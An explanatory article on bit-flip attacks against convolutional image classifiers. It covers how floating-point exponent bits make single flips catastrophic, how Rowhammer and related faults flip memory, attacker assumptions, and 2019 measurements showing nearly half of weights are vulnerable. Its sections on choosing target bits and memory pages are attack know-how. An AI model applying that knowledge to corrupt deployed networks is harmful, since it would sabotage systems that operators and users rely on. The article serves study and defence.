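# Bit-flip attacks on convolutional neural networks: exponent bits and progressive bit search

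## How weights are stored and how a stored bit can flip

A bit-flip attack (BFA) changes chosen bits of a deployed neural network in memory, usually bits of its weights, the numbers the network learned in training. The attacker does not alter the training data or the users' images. Afterward, the network may misclassify nearly everything, or it may work as before except on certain images, for which it gives an answer the attacker picked. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, at first on image classifiers, most of which were convolutional neural networks.

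Engineers can usually prune many of a convolutional network's weights, or round them coarsely, and lose little accuracy. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters lowered a classifier's accuracy by at most 5%. Yet a handful of well-chosen bit flips can ruin the same sort of network, partly because of what the network computes and partly because of how computers store numbers.

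### What a convolutional network computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each of which is a small block of weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image has 27 weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and adds another learned number, the bias. It repeats this at every position to produce a new grid, called a channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, which the next layer takes as input in place of the three colour values. Because the layer uses the same filter weights at every position, one wrong weight disturbs a whole channel.

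Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear function to each number. This is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, however large they are. The last layer is normally fully connected, so each of its outputs has a separate weight for every input. It gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The networks that Hong and colleagues examined range from 21,840 parameters, for a small network that reads handwritten digits, to 138 million for VGG16, a well-known photograph classifier.

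Training measures the network's error with the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the right class. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with a small change in each weight. Training uses it to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker who has the weights can compute the same gradient to find which weight changes would raise the loss fastest.

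The weights stay constant after training. The computer loads them into main memory and reads them again for every image, so a flipped bit affects every later output.

### Floating-point weights

Most networks come out of training with weights in 32-bit floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent E, and 23 bits give the mantissa, the digits of the number within one power of two. The value is

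(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(E − 127)

The leading 1 is implicit, so it is not stored. The exponent field is unsigned, and subtracting 127 from it lets it represent negative exponents as well as positive ones. This 127 is called the exponent bias and is unrelated to the biases in a layer. Ordinary numbers use E from 1 to 254. The format reserves E = 0 for zero and extremely small numbers, and E = 255 for infinity and "not a number", the result of undefined operations.

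Hong and colleagues use 0.15625 as their example. It equals 1.25 × 2^−3, so the sign bit is 0 and E is −3 + 127 = 124, or 01111100 in binary. The mantissa has to express the 0.25 after the leading 1, which in binary is 01 followed by 21 zeros. The whole number in memory is therefore

0 01111100 01000000000000000000000

If bits are numbered from right to left starting at 1, the mantissa occupies bits 1 to 23, the exponent occupies bits 24 to 31, and the sign is bit 32. The "31st bit" often mentioned in this literature is the most significant exponent bit.

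A flip in the mantissa changes the number but keeps it between the same two consecutive powers of two. For example, flipping the 16th bit of 0.15625 gives 0.15673828. (Hong and colleagues print 0.15625828, which looks like a typo.) A flip in the exponent multiplies or divides the number by a power of two, which is 2^128 for the top exponent bit.

Many networks now run on 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones. Two formats are common. Half precision, also called FP16, shortens the exponent to five bits, which reduces the range. The other format, bfloat16, which Google developed for its machine-learning chips, is the upper half of a 32-bit float, so it keeps all eight exponent bits but only seven mantissa bits.

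| Format | Exponent bits | Exponent bias | Mantissa bits | Largest finite value | 0.15625 in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 8 | 127 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0 01111100 0100… |
| Half precision | 5 | 15 | 10 | 65,504 | 0 01100 0100000000 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 127 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0 01111100 0100000 |

### Integer weights

A quantised network stores each weight as a small integer. Rakin, He and Fan describe a typical scheme in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019). All the weights in a layer share one step size, or scale, equal to the layer's largest weight divided by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits per weight. With 8 bits the divisor is 127. The scheme divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores only that integer.

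If the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, the scale is 0.005. A weight of 0.15625 becomes 31.25 steps, which rounds to 31, so the network computes with 31 × 0.005 = 0.155 instead. A weight of −0.2 becomes −40.

Computers store signed integers in two's complement. The lower seven bits of a byte are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, but the top bit is worth −128. So 31 is 00011111, which is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, and −40 is 11011000, which is −128 + 64 + 16 + 8. This format has no exponent, so flipping a bit changes the stored integer by exactly that bit's place value, and a single flip moves an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps of the layer's scale.

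Some quantisation schemes subtract an offset, the zero point, before multiplying by the scale, and some give each channel its own scale. Quantisation rarely covers the whole network. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, point out that software for integer-only inference commonly keeps each layer's biases as 32-bit integers beside the 8-bit weights. The bias has to be added, at the same scale, to a running total of many products of 8-bit numbers, and that total needs 32 bits to avoid overflow. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps the biases of its quantised layers in floating point. These exceptions take up little storage, since the 8-bit weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits in the six convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues measured.

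### What makes a bit flip

Main memory consists of DRAM chips, in which each cell holds one bit as the charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory recharges every cell, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows. To read one cell, the chip has to switch on the whole row, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak faster. If a program makes the chip switch on a row often enough between two recharges, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that it reads as the opposite bit. This fault is called Rowhammer. The program can cause it without having permission to write to the neighbouring row, which may belong to somebody else's program.

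The researchers who described Rowhammer in 2014 tested 129 memory modules made by three manufacturers between 2008 and 2014. *RowHammer* (2019), a later review of that work, reports that 110 of the modules showed errors, the oldest dating from 2010. Manufacturers have since added countermeasures, though *Retrospective* (2023) notes that two major vendors did not publish papers on theirs until 2023.

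Even in a vulnerable module, an attacker can't flip any bit at will. Small manufacturing differences make some cells leak faster than others, and only these weak cells flip. Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements on 40 DDR4 modules with a median of 33 flippable bits per million. That is about one per 4-kilobyte page (32,768 bits), the unit in which an operating system allocates memory. Chips also differ greatly. Across the 12 memory configurations in the database that Hong and colleagues used, the number of flips from 0 to 1 ranged from 1,365 to 21,538.

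*RowHammer* (2016) reports that in ten runs of the same test, more than 70% of the cells that failed at all failed every time, so an attacker can find out in advance which cells of a given chip will flip. The same tests showed that a cell flips in only one direction. Because flips result from a loss of charge, cells that represent a 1 with a charged capacitor went only from 1 to 0, and cells that represent a 1 with an empty capacitor went only from 0 to 1. A weak cell in the right position is therefore useless for attacking a network if the weight's bit already has the value to which the cell decays.

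Attackers can also cause such faults without Rowhammer. A finely focused laser can flip individual bits in an exposed chip. Running a processor at a voltage or clock frequency outside its specification can cause timing errors that corrupt data. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) also lists clock glitching, in which the attacker inserts an extra pulse into the chip's clock signal. According to the survey, these methods generally need physical access to the hardware, whereas an attacker can use Rowhammer remotely. Lasers do need physical access, but Hong and colleagues mention CLKSCREW, an attack that disturbs voltage and frequency on mobile processors using only software. Rowhammer remains the most common choice, appearing in 45.5% of the articles the survey counted.

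### What the attacker knows and controls

Papers on bit-flip attacks generally assume that the victim trained the network honestly or obtained an intact copy, and that the attacker interferes only after deployment. In a typical setting, several customers share a cloud server, and the attacker's program runs on the same physical machine as the victim's. Papers differ in their other assumptions, so a reported number of flips means little unless those assumptions are also given.

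A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights. Rakin and colleagues assume this, and also give the attacker a small sample of images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet, which is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their attacker does not have the correct labels, so it uses the intact network's predictions instead. The 2023 survey describes an attacker who also knows the training data and the defences. It justifies the assumption on the grounds that many models are openly available and that a defence designed against an overestimated attacker is safer. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the network. The attacker in the work of Abumandour and colleagues falls in between, knowing the architecture and the size of each block of parameters but none of the weights.

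Control over the flips matters as much as knowledge of the weights. Hong and colleagues distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended place in the victim's memory, from a "blind" one, who causes flips without knowing where in the network they land. A blind attacker cannot make use of knowing the weights. A surgical attacker can aim for the same bit position in whichever weight is within reach, even without knowing the weights' values.

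Abumandour and colleagues describe an attacker who targets particular small blocks of parameters and accepts a flip anywhere inside them, rather than requiring one exact bit. This makes finding a usable page much more likely on memory with few flippable bits. Suppose a module has only 0.01 flippable bits per million and the attacker has examined one gibibyte, or 262,144 pages. Any given position within a page is flippable with probability 10^−8, so the chance that at least one page has a flippable bit at the required position is about 262,144 × 10^−8, or 0.0026, which is the figure they give for one exact bit. When any bit of the target blocks will do, the probability rises to between 0.948 and 1.000, depending on the network.

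Much of the early work assumed that an attacker could flip exactly the bits they chose. Rakin and colleagues present their contribution as the search for the most damaging bits and rely on Rowhammer to flip them. Such results show how fragile a network is when the attacker can flip any bit, but on real memory the attacker usually has far fewer bits to choose from.

### Measures of damage

An untargeted attack tries to lower overall accuracy, normally top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. To compare networks that start from different levels, Hong and colleagues define the relative accuracy drop (RAD):

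RAD = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

They call a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits alone produces an RAD above 0.1. This threshold is fairly low, and the number of percentage points it represents depends on the network's starting accuracy. Their AlexNet classifier for ImageNet starts at 56.52% and reaches the threshold after losing 5.7 points, while their VGG16 for CIFAR-10 starts at 91.34% and has to lose 9.1.

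A network whose answers carry no information about the input still has chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Abumandour and colleagues define chance accuracy as the accuracy of always naming the most common class, which gives the same figure when all classes are equally frequent and a higher one when they are not. The RAD of a network that guesses at random depends on chance accuracy. It is only 0.89 for the VGG16 just mentioned, but would be 0.998 for AlexNet on ImageNet.

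Targeted attacks need different measures because the attacker wants chosen inputs to land in a chosen class while most other answers stay correct, so that nobody notices. A backdoor attack has a related aim, which is to produce the wrong answer only when the image carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. For both, the attack success rate is usually the share of attacked images that receive the attacker's class, and it has to be read together with the accuracy on all other images. Hong and colleagues allowed an RAD of less than 0.05 in their targeted experiment. In untargeted work, the same term often means the share of repeated attack runs that reach a set goal. For example, Abumandour and colleagues report success rates of 81.5% and more, which count the runs that reduced a network to chance accuracy.

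The size of an attack is the number of bit flips it makes. Rakin and colleagues count the flips needed to push a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy below 11%. They also report the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between the original and final weights. This can be smaller than the number of flips because a search may flip a bit and later flip it back. In one run against a 4-bit version of ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, 23 flips left only 21 bits changed.

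## Why a flipped exponent bit does so much damage

### Graceful degradation

Until 2019, researchers mostly expected a network to lose accuracy gradually as errors built up in its weights, which they called graceful degradation. As evidence, later work cited an experiment with 2,600 random errors among 2.5 million parameters from *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (Qin, Sun and Vucinic, 2017). The three researchers, at the storage maker Western Digital, wanted to know whether a chip that holds a network could do without error correction, which takes up 10% to 20% extra storage. They flipped each stored bit independently with a fixed probability and measured the resulting accuracy. A network of about 330,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits scored 99.59% without errors and still averaged 96.95% over 40 copies with 1% of all bits flipped, or some 53,000 bits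 per copy. Accuracy was more fragile in more complex networks and on harder image collections.

However, Qin and colleagues stored the weights of all these networks as integers rather than in floating point. They divided the range between the smallest and largest weight into 2^16 equal steps and stored only the step number, so a single flip could move a weight by at most half the range. They chose this encoding because a flip in floating point can change a weight far more. In half precision, flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of about 0.33 into 21,840, and they warned that such a value "will totally destroy the learned neural network". If the 2,600 errors had been random flips in 32-bit floats, about 81 of them would have hit a top exponent bit, since each float has one such bit among its 32.

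The first deliberate attacks did not single out these bits either. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, simulated a white-box attacker who causes a misclassification by altering one bias or a few weights. They did not ask which stored bits would take the least effort to change. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) also targeted parameters rather than individual bits. Its method looks for changes that produce chosen misclassifications while keeping overall accuracy, and it minimises the number and size of the parameter changes. But the size of a change is a poor guide to the number of flips it needs. Moving a 32-bit weight from 0.15625 to 0.2 takes 13 flips, whereas one flip can move it to about 5.3 × 10^37.

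### What each bit is worth

The exponent field E is an ordinary binary integer. If j numbers its bits from the right, starting at 0, then bit j is worth 2^j, and flipping it from 0 to 1 adds 2^j to E. The power of two in the weight changes accordingly:

2^(E + 2^j − 127) = 2^(2^j) × 2^(E − 127)

Flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1, counting from 0 at the least significant bit, multiplies the weight by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by the same factor. For the eight exponent bits of a 32-bit float, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 × 10^9, about 1.8 × 10^19 and, for the top exponent bit, 2^128 or about 3.4 × 10^38. The factors are the same in bfloat16. Half precision has only five exponent bits, so its largest factor is 2^16, or 65,536.

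For 0.15625, whose exponent field is 01111100, single flips in a 32-bit float have these effects:

| Bit | Flip direction | New exponent field | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (sign) | 0 to 1 | 01111100 | −0.15625 |
| 31st (top exponent bit) | 0 to 1 | 11111100 | 5.3 × 10^37 |
| 30th | 1 to 0 | 00111100 | 8.5 × 10^−21 |
| 29th | 1 to 0 | 01011100 | 3.6 × 10^−11 |
| 28th | 1 to 0 | 01101100 | 0.0000024 |
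| 27th | 1 to 0 | 01110100 | 0.00061 |
| 26th | 1 to 0 | 01111000 | 0.0098 |
| 25th | 0 to 1 | 01111110 | 0.625 |
| 24th | 0 to 1 | 01111101 | 0.3125 |
| 23rd (top mantissa bit) | 0 to 1 | 01111100 | 0.21875 |

Half precision stores the same weight with the exponent field 01100. Flipping the top bit gives 11100, or 28, and the weight becomes 1.25 × 2^(28 − 15) = 10,240. This is far smaller than 10^37 but still 65,536 times the original weight.

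Flipping the sign bit changes a weight by twice its magnitude, which is 0.3125 here. Flipping the top mantissa bit changes it by half of the weight's power of two, or 0.0625, and each lower mantissa bit changes it half as much as the one above. These changes are small for weights of ordinary size, although attacks published since 2024 have done serious damage by choosing the right sign bits.

### Weights of 1 or more, and weights of 0

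The rule of multiplying by 2^(2^j) holds only while E stays between 1 and 254. For the top exponent bit, this means that the size of the weight decides what happens:

- Below magnitude 1, E is at most 126. Adding 128 gives at most 254, so the result is a finite and usually enormous number.
- From 1 up to 2, E is exactly 127, or 01111111. The flip produces 11111111, the pattern reserved for infinity and "not a number" (NaN). A weight of exactly 1 has a mantissa of zeros and becomes infinity. Every other weight in this interval becomes NaN.
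- From 2 upwards, the top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the weight to almost nothing. A weight of 5 becomes about 1.5 × 10^−38.

Zero is a separate exception because its exponent and mantissa bits are all 0. Setting the top exponent bit gives E = 128 with a mantissa of 1.0, which is the number 2. A pruned network that stores removed connections as exact zeros therefore has many weights that this flip cannot make huge. These thresholds are the same in half precision and bfloat16, because in each format the exponent bias is one less than the value of the top exponent bit.

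A weight that becomes infinity or NaN can turn all the class scores into NaN, because any sum or product involving NaN is NaN, and so is infinity times 0. This spreads through the network unless the software's version of ReLU replaces NaN with 0. A program can detect the failure by checking the scores for NaN. If the weight is instead huge but finite, the network may still output a class for every image, with very large but valid scores.

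### The bits of trained weights

Most trained weights are well below 1 in magnitude. *The Impact of Faults on DNNs* (Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly all the weights in LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, were between −0.6 and 0.6, and most were between −0.1 and 0.1. The most common exponent field was 01111001, which covers magnitudes from about 0.016 to 0.031. *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024) found that the top exponent bit was 1 in only 13 of the 221,794 parameters of a 32-bit MobileNetV1, a compact network trained to detect people in photographs. An attacker who flips this bit in almost any weight can therefore expect to change it from 0 to 1, which is the harmful direction.

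The other seven exponent bits are much less useful to an attacker. As long as the top exponent bit is 0, E cannot exceed 127, so flipping one of them cannot raise a weight to 2 or more. In typical weights, the higher ones are also already 1. Hong and colleagues point out that the 28th, 29th and 30th bits are all 1 for magnitudes from about 0.00003 up to 2, where the exponent field runs from 01110000 to 01111111. Flipping one of these three bits shrinks the weight to nearly zero, which in effect prunes a single connection.

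Flipping a lower exponent bit has more mixed effects, but can sometimes do harm. A weight of 0.005 has the exponent field 01110111, so flipping its 27th bit multiplies it by 256 and gives 1.28. In a layer whose other weights are around 0.02, that is a large outlier, though far smaller than 10^37.

Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020), in *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, found the same asymmetry while looking for a more efficient form of error correction: errors from 0 to 1 did more harm than errors from 1 to 0. They trained an algorithm to choose which bit positions to protect in each layer of VGG16 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. To their surprise, it sometimes did better than a simpler version that always protected the leading bits. A likely reason is that the second and third exponent bits were 1 in nearly every weight, so protecting them mostly prevented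 flips that the network would have tolerated.

*eXmY* (2024) shows the general shape of the distribution in exponent histograms for 32-bit and bfloat16 numbers. The count doubles from one exponent to the next until it peaks, then drops sharply. This doubling is expected if values are spread evenly around zero, because each interval between powers of two is twice as wide as the one below it. The sharp drop means that very few weights are large enough to have the top exponent bit set.

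Large language models show a similar concentration. *LCT* (2026) reports that most bfloat16 weights in Nemotron-H-8B have exponents near −7 and −8, or magnitudes between about 0.004 and 0.016. The mantissa bits are far less predictable. In the embedding models that *EFloat* (2021) examined, which represent items as lists of numbers, the top mantissa bit was 1 in 41.5% of values. The share rose to almost 50% by the seventh bit and stayed there. The embedding models were not image classifiers, but the low-order mantissa bits of convolutional weights are probably no more regular.

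### One huge weight on its way to the output

Suppose the top exponent bit flips in one weight of a first-layer filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and the weight becomes 5.3 × 10^37. Where that weight multiplies a pixel value of 0.5, the product is about 2.7 × 10^37. The filter's other 26 products may add up to about 1. A 32-bit float keeps only about seven significant decimal digits, so adding them doesn't change the result. The filter now outputs one colour of the image, shifted by at most a pixel in each direction and multiplied by the corrupted weight, and no longer detects the pattern it learned.

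ReLU stops the damage only where the result is negative. In most layers after the first, the inputs come out of an earlier ReLU and cannot be negative, so the sign of the damaged weight determines whether ReLU stops the damage. A huge negative weight sets its channel to zero wherever the input is not zero, and a network with dozens of channels can usually work without one. Hong and colleagues give this as the reason positive weights were more dangerous in their tests. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) express it as a formula in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. If the correct value before ReLU is a positive number y, an error that lowers it can change ReLU's output by at most y, but an error that raises it passes through at full size.

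In the next layer the damage spreads to every channel, because every filter there takes the damaged channel as input. Even a weight of 0.02 turns 2.7 × 10^37 into about 5 × 10^35, which is so large that the image features in the intact channels no longer influence the filter's output. Filters whose weights on the damaged channel are mostly positive produce huge outputs, and filters whose weights on it are mostly negative produce zeros.

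The pooling and normalisation layers in between do little to stop this. Many networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a channel, so it keeps the spike. Average pooling over four values only divides a lone spike by four. Batch normalisation rescales each channel, but after training it uses fixed constants suited to values of ordinary size.

In the last layer, the class with the largest weights on the huge values wins, nearly regardless of the image. If every image ends up in the same class, the network has chance accuracy. In the LeNet5 of Malekzadeh and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight cut accuracy from 99% to about 10%, which is the chance level for ten digits. They flipped all 32 bits of that weight one at a time, and no other position had a comparable effect. (They write that such a flip may enlarge a weight by a factor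 of 2^122. The power of two in the weight goes from 2^−6 to 2^122, so the factor is 2^128.)

Later sums can also overflow. The largest finite 32-bit float is only about 6.4 times as large as 5.3 × 10^37, so adding several such values can produce infinity. When a later layer multiplies several infinities by positive and negative weights and adds the results, it gets NaN. Half precision is no safer, since its maximum of 65,504 is also about 6.4 times as large as 10,240.

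If the size of the spike causes the damage, limiting its size should help. Malekzadeh and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This lowered the intact network's accuracy by about one percentage point. They then flipped one exponent bit in each of 20 weights in a convolutional layer and repeated the test 100 times. The sigmoid version withstood the flips much better than the ReLU version. Switching from max pooling to average pooling reduced the number of collapses, but in a few runs the spike still passed through and destroyed the accuracy.

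The evidence on which layers are most sensitive is less consistent. In LeNet5, random flips did more harm in the two convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest this is because an early spike has more of the network left to spread through. They also cite an earlier LeNet experiment by Neggaz and colleagues, which found the fully connected layers far more sensitive. The explanation given there is that max pooling after the convolutions can mask abnormal values. This is plausible for abnormally small values, but max pooling keeps large ones.

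### The expected error of a damaged weight

Bacellar and colleagues also calculated how far random flips throw off a neuron on average. Their neuron computes y = Σ w_i x_i, the sum of its inputs x_i multiplied by its weights w_i. Every stored bit flips independently with probability p, which turns each w_i into a random number w_i′ and the output into y′. If Γ_i is the mean of w_i′ and Ω_i is the mean of its square, the expected squared error is

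E[(y′ − y)²] = Σ x_i² (Ω_i − Γ_i²) + (Σ x_i (Γ_i − w_i))²

E[…] is the average over all possible patterns of flips. The first term measures how widely the damaged weights scatter around their means, and the second measures how far those means are from the original weights.

The number format enters through Ω_i. Because the bits flip independently, Ω_i is a product of separate averages for the sign, the mantissa and the exponent. The squared sign is always 1, and the squared mantissa stays below 4. The exponent part of a 32-bit weight is

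2^(2(E − 127)) × Π [(1 − p) + p × 2^(±2 × 2^j)]

The product runs over the exponent bits, with a plus sign for each 0 bit and a minus sign for each 1 bit. A 1 bit therefore contributes a factor slightly below 1. If the top exponent bit is 0, it contributes 1 − p + p × 2^256, and 2^256 is about 10^77. In a format with k exponent bits, the corresponding power is 2^(2^k), which is why Bacellar and colleagues call the worst-case growth doubly exponential. For half precision, k = 5 and the power is only 2^32.

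For the weight 0.15625, Ω is about 2.8 × 10^75 × p. A theorem in the same paper gives the scatter of a B-bit two's complement integer weight as p(1 − p)(4^B − 1)/3 times the square of the quantization step. For 8 bits and a step of 0.005, that is about 0.55 × p. Almost all of the difference comes from the top exponent bit of the floating-point weight.

Averages like these are a poor guide to how often severe errors happen, because a few enormous errors dominate the mean. In a network of 20 million weights with p = 10^−9, about 98% of copies have no flipped top exponent bit and should work much as before. Yet the expected squared error of one weight of 0.15625 is around 10^66.

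The theorem excludes infinity and NaN because any p above zero gives some chance that all exponent bits end up as 1, which would make the average error infinite or undefined. The product formula still includes this all-ones pattern, but as the finite power 2^128, because it treats every exponent bit separately. This hardly matters for 0.15625, since three particular bits would have to flip together to produce the pattern. For a weight between 1 and 2, flipping the top exponent bit is enough, and the formula then uses an enormous finite number where the memory holds infinity or NaN.

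Bacellar and colleagues tested their theory mainly on small, fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. The 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point versions collapsed at an error rate of around 10^−5. A digit reader of this size, with the usual 784 input pixels, has about 200,000 weights, so that rate flips roughly two top exponent bits in the whole network. Qin and colleagues' 2017 digit reader, which stored its weights as step numbers, lost less than three points at an error rate a thousand times higher. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design, but it suggests that the number format contributed a good deal to the graceful degradation seen in 2017.

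Width also mattered in these tests. At an error rate of 10^−5, a digit-recognition network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 lost little. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to the second term of the theorem, which can grow with the square of the number of inputs to a neuron, but the hidden neurons have 784 inputs at either width. The difference in the number of weights may be a simpler and sufficient explanation. The wider network has sixteen times as many, so about eight of its top exponent bits flip at that rate, compared with an average of about 0.5 in the narrower one.

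## 2019: single-bit damage measured in nineteen image classifiers

One flipped exponent bit can ruin a network, but arithmetic alone doesn't show how many of a trained network's weights are vulnerable. To count them, Hong and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in 19 trained image classifiers and measured the accuracy of each damaged copy. They presented the results at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2019.

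### The networks and the shortcuts

Eight of the networks read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images that includes 10,000 for testing. Five of these are versions of a small design called Base, and three are versions of LeNet5. Six more networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The remaining five, AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, classify ImageNet photographs and are well-known designs that were publicly available already trained. The versions of a design differ in features such as width, so comparing them can show what affects how fragile a network is.

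For MNIST, Hong and colleagues tested every bit. Base has 21,840 parameters of 32 bits each, which meant 698,880 damaged copies, each tested on 10,000 images. The same procedure would have taken about 942 days for the ImageNet version of VGG16, so they took shortcuts with the larger networks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits flipped | all 32 | exponent bits | top exponent bit only |
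| Parameters tested | all | all | 20,000 at random, repeated five times |
| Test images | all 10,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 50,000 |

The threshold for a vulnerable parameter was a relative accuracy drop (RAD) of 0.1. In *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong (2020) explains that the researchers chose this threshold because earlier work had found it hard to do that much damage with either bad training data or random errors.

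Hong and colleagues call their ImageNet counts conservative because testing only the top exponent bit misses any weight that is vulnerable solely through another bit. The complete MNIST tests suggest that few vulnerable weights are missed this way. Base had 11,019 harmful flips in 10,972 vulnerable parameters, so nearly every vulnerable parameter had exactly one harmful bit, usually the top exponent bit.

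A random sample of 20,000 parameters is large enough to estimate the vulnerable share to within about one percentage point, but it gives very little information about small layers. About three-quarters of VGG16's 138 million parameters are in its first fully connected layer, while its first convolutional layer has only 1,792. All five samples together would include about one parameter from that convolutional layer. Sampling also can't find the single most damaging bit in the network, which is the one an attacker would want.

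The image samples look less reliable. A random tenth of ImageNet's test images should give an accuracy within about one and a half points of that for the full set. For all five networks, accuracy on the sample was lower by much more than that, from 3.8 points for InceptionV3 to 15.2 for VGG16 (64.28% against 79.52%). Hong and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy probably matters little for flips that destroy the network, but it could move borderline weights across the threshold.

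### Nearly half of all weights

The table gives the share of vulnerable parameters in each network and the largest RAD that any tested flip caused. The RAD figures come from Hong and colleagues' conference slides.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Vulnerable | Largest RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 21,840 | 50.2% | 0.98 |
| | Base, twice as wide | 85,670 | 50.0% | 0.99 |
| | Base with PReLU | 21,843 | 99.2% | 0.99 |
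| | Base with dropout | 21,840 | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| | Base with dropout and batch normalisation | 21,962 | 51.0% | 0.99 |
| | LeNet5 | 61,706 | 46.8% | 0.99 |
| | LeNet5 with dropout | 61,706 | 45.1% | 0.99 |
| | LeNet5 with dropout and batch normalisation | 62,598 | 49.0% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Base | 776,394 | 46.8% | 0.94 |
| | Base, half as wide | 197,726 | 46.7% | 0.93 |
| | Base with dropout | 776,394 | 40.5% | 0.94 |
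| | Base with dropout and batch normalisation | 777,806 | 46.0% | 0.97 |
| | AlexNet | 2.5 million | 47.3% | 0.96 |
| | VGG16 | 14.7 million | 46.2% | 0.99 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 61.1 million | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| | VGG16 | 138.4 million | 42.1% | 0.99 |
| | ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 47.8% | 1.00 |
| | DenseNet161 | 28.9 million | 49.0% | 1.00 |
| | InceptionV3 | 27.2 million | 40.8% | 1.00 |

(The CIFAR-10 Base network is a different design from the MNIST one.)

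Some of these flips left the network less accurate than random guessing. A digit classifier that guesses at random has an RAD of about 0.9, while one with an RAD of 0.98 is only about 2% accurate. Hong remarks that this accuracy is far lower than expected but gives no reason. Either the damaged network still responds to the image and is systematically wrong, or the test counted invalid scores such as NaN as errors.

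Vulnerable weights differ in how much damage they do, so the share of weights counted as vulnerable depends on the threshold. In an example from the conference slides, a flip turned a weight of 0.3504 into 1.2 × 10^38 and cut the digit reader's accuracy from 98.53% to 57.52%. For LeNet5, the vulnerable share was about 40% at an RAD above 0.5 and shrank further at higher thresholds. For ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, it stayed almost the same even at an RAD above 0.8, so flips that caused notable damage in these three networks usually caused severe damage.

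### Flip direction and sign

Hong and colleagues counted harmful flips by direction in five of the networks. Every one went from 0 to 1. In LeNet5, for example, there were 28,902 harmful flips from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. This agrees with the arithmetic of the exponent. (One entry in this count seems to have the wrong label. It gives 314,768 harmful flips for the CIFAR-10 Base network, which is fewer than that network's 363,630 vulnerable parameters. The number fits the version with dropout, which has 314,745.)

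About half of the weights are vulnerable because about half are positive, and ReLU usually blocks the spike from a negative weight. Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing ReLU in the Base digit reader with PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned factor instead of blocking them. The vulnerable share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. Choosing an activation function for slightly better accuracy can therefore nearly double the number of weights an attacker can use.

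In LeNet5's first and last layers, negative weights were vulnerable even with ReLU. Hong and colleagues suggest that damaging a first-layer weight resembles damaging the image itself. A more specific reason may be that many programs shift pixel values to average about zero, which makes dark pixels negative. Multiplying a negative pixel value by a huge negative weight gives a huge positive number, which ReLU lets through.

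The last layer has no ReLU after it, so a huge negative weight there can give one class such a low score that the network never predicts it. The network then misclassifies all of that class's images, which make up about a tenth of MNIST. This gives a RAD close to 0.1, so some of these weights may only just qualify as vulnerable. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, losing one class would barely reduce accuracy.

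### Width, training methods and architecture

Doubling the width of every layer left the share of vulnerable weights almost unchanged, at 50.2% and 50.0% for the two digit classifiers and 46.7% and 46.8% for the two CIFAR-10 networks. Because a wider network has more weights, an attacker who can choose among them has more targets, but one who flips a random bit has about the same odds of success.

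Hong and colleagues expected batch normalisation and dropout to make the networks less vulnerable. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Both methods led to smaller weights in the CIFAR-10 networks, but they reduced the share of vulnerable parameters by at most 6.3 percentage points. This surprised the researchers, but exponent arithmetic offers a simple explanation. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes even a weight of 0.01 far too large for the network to tolerate.

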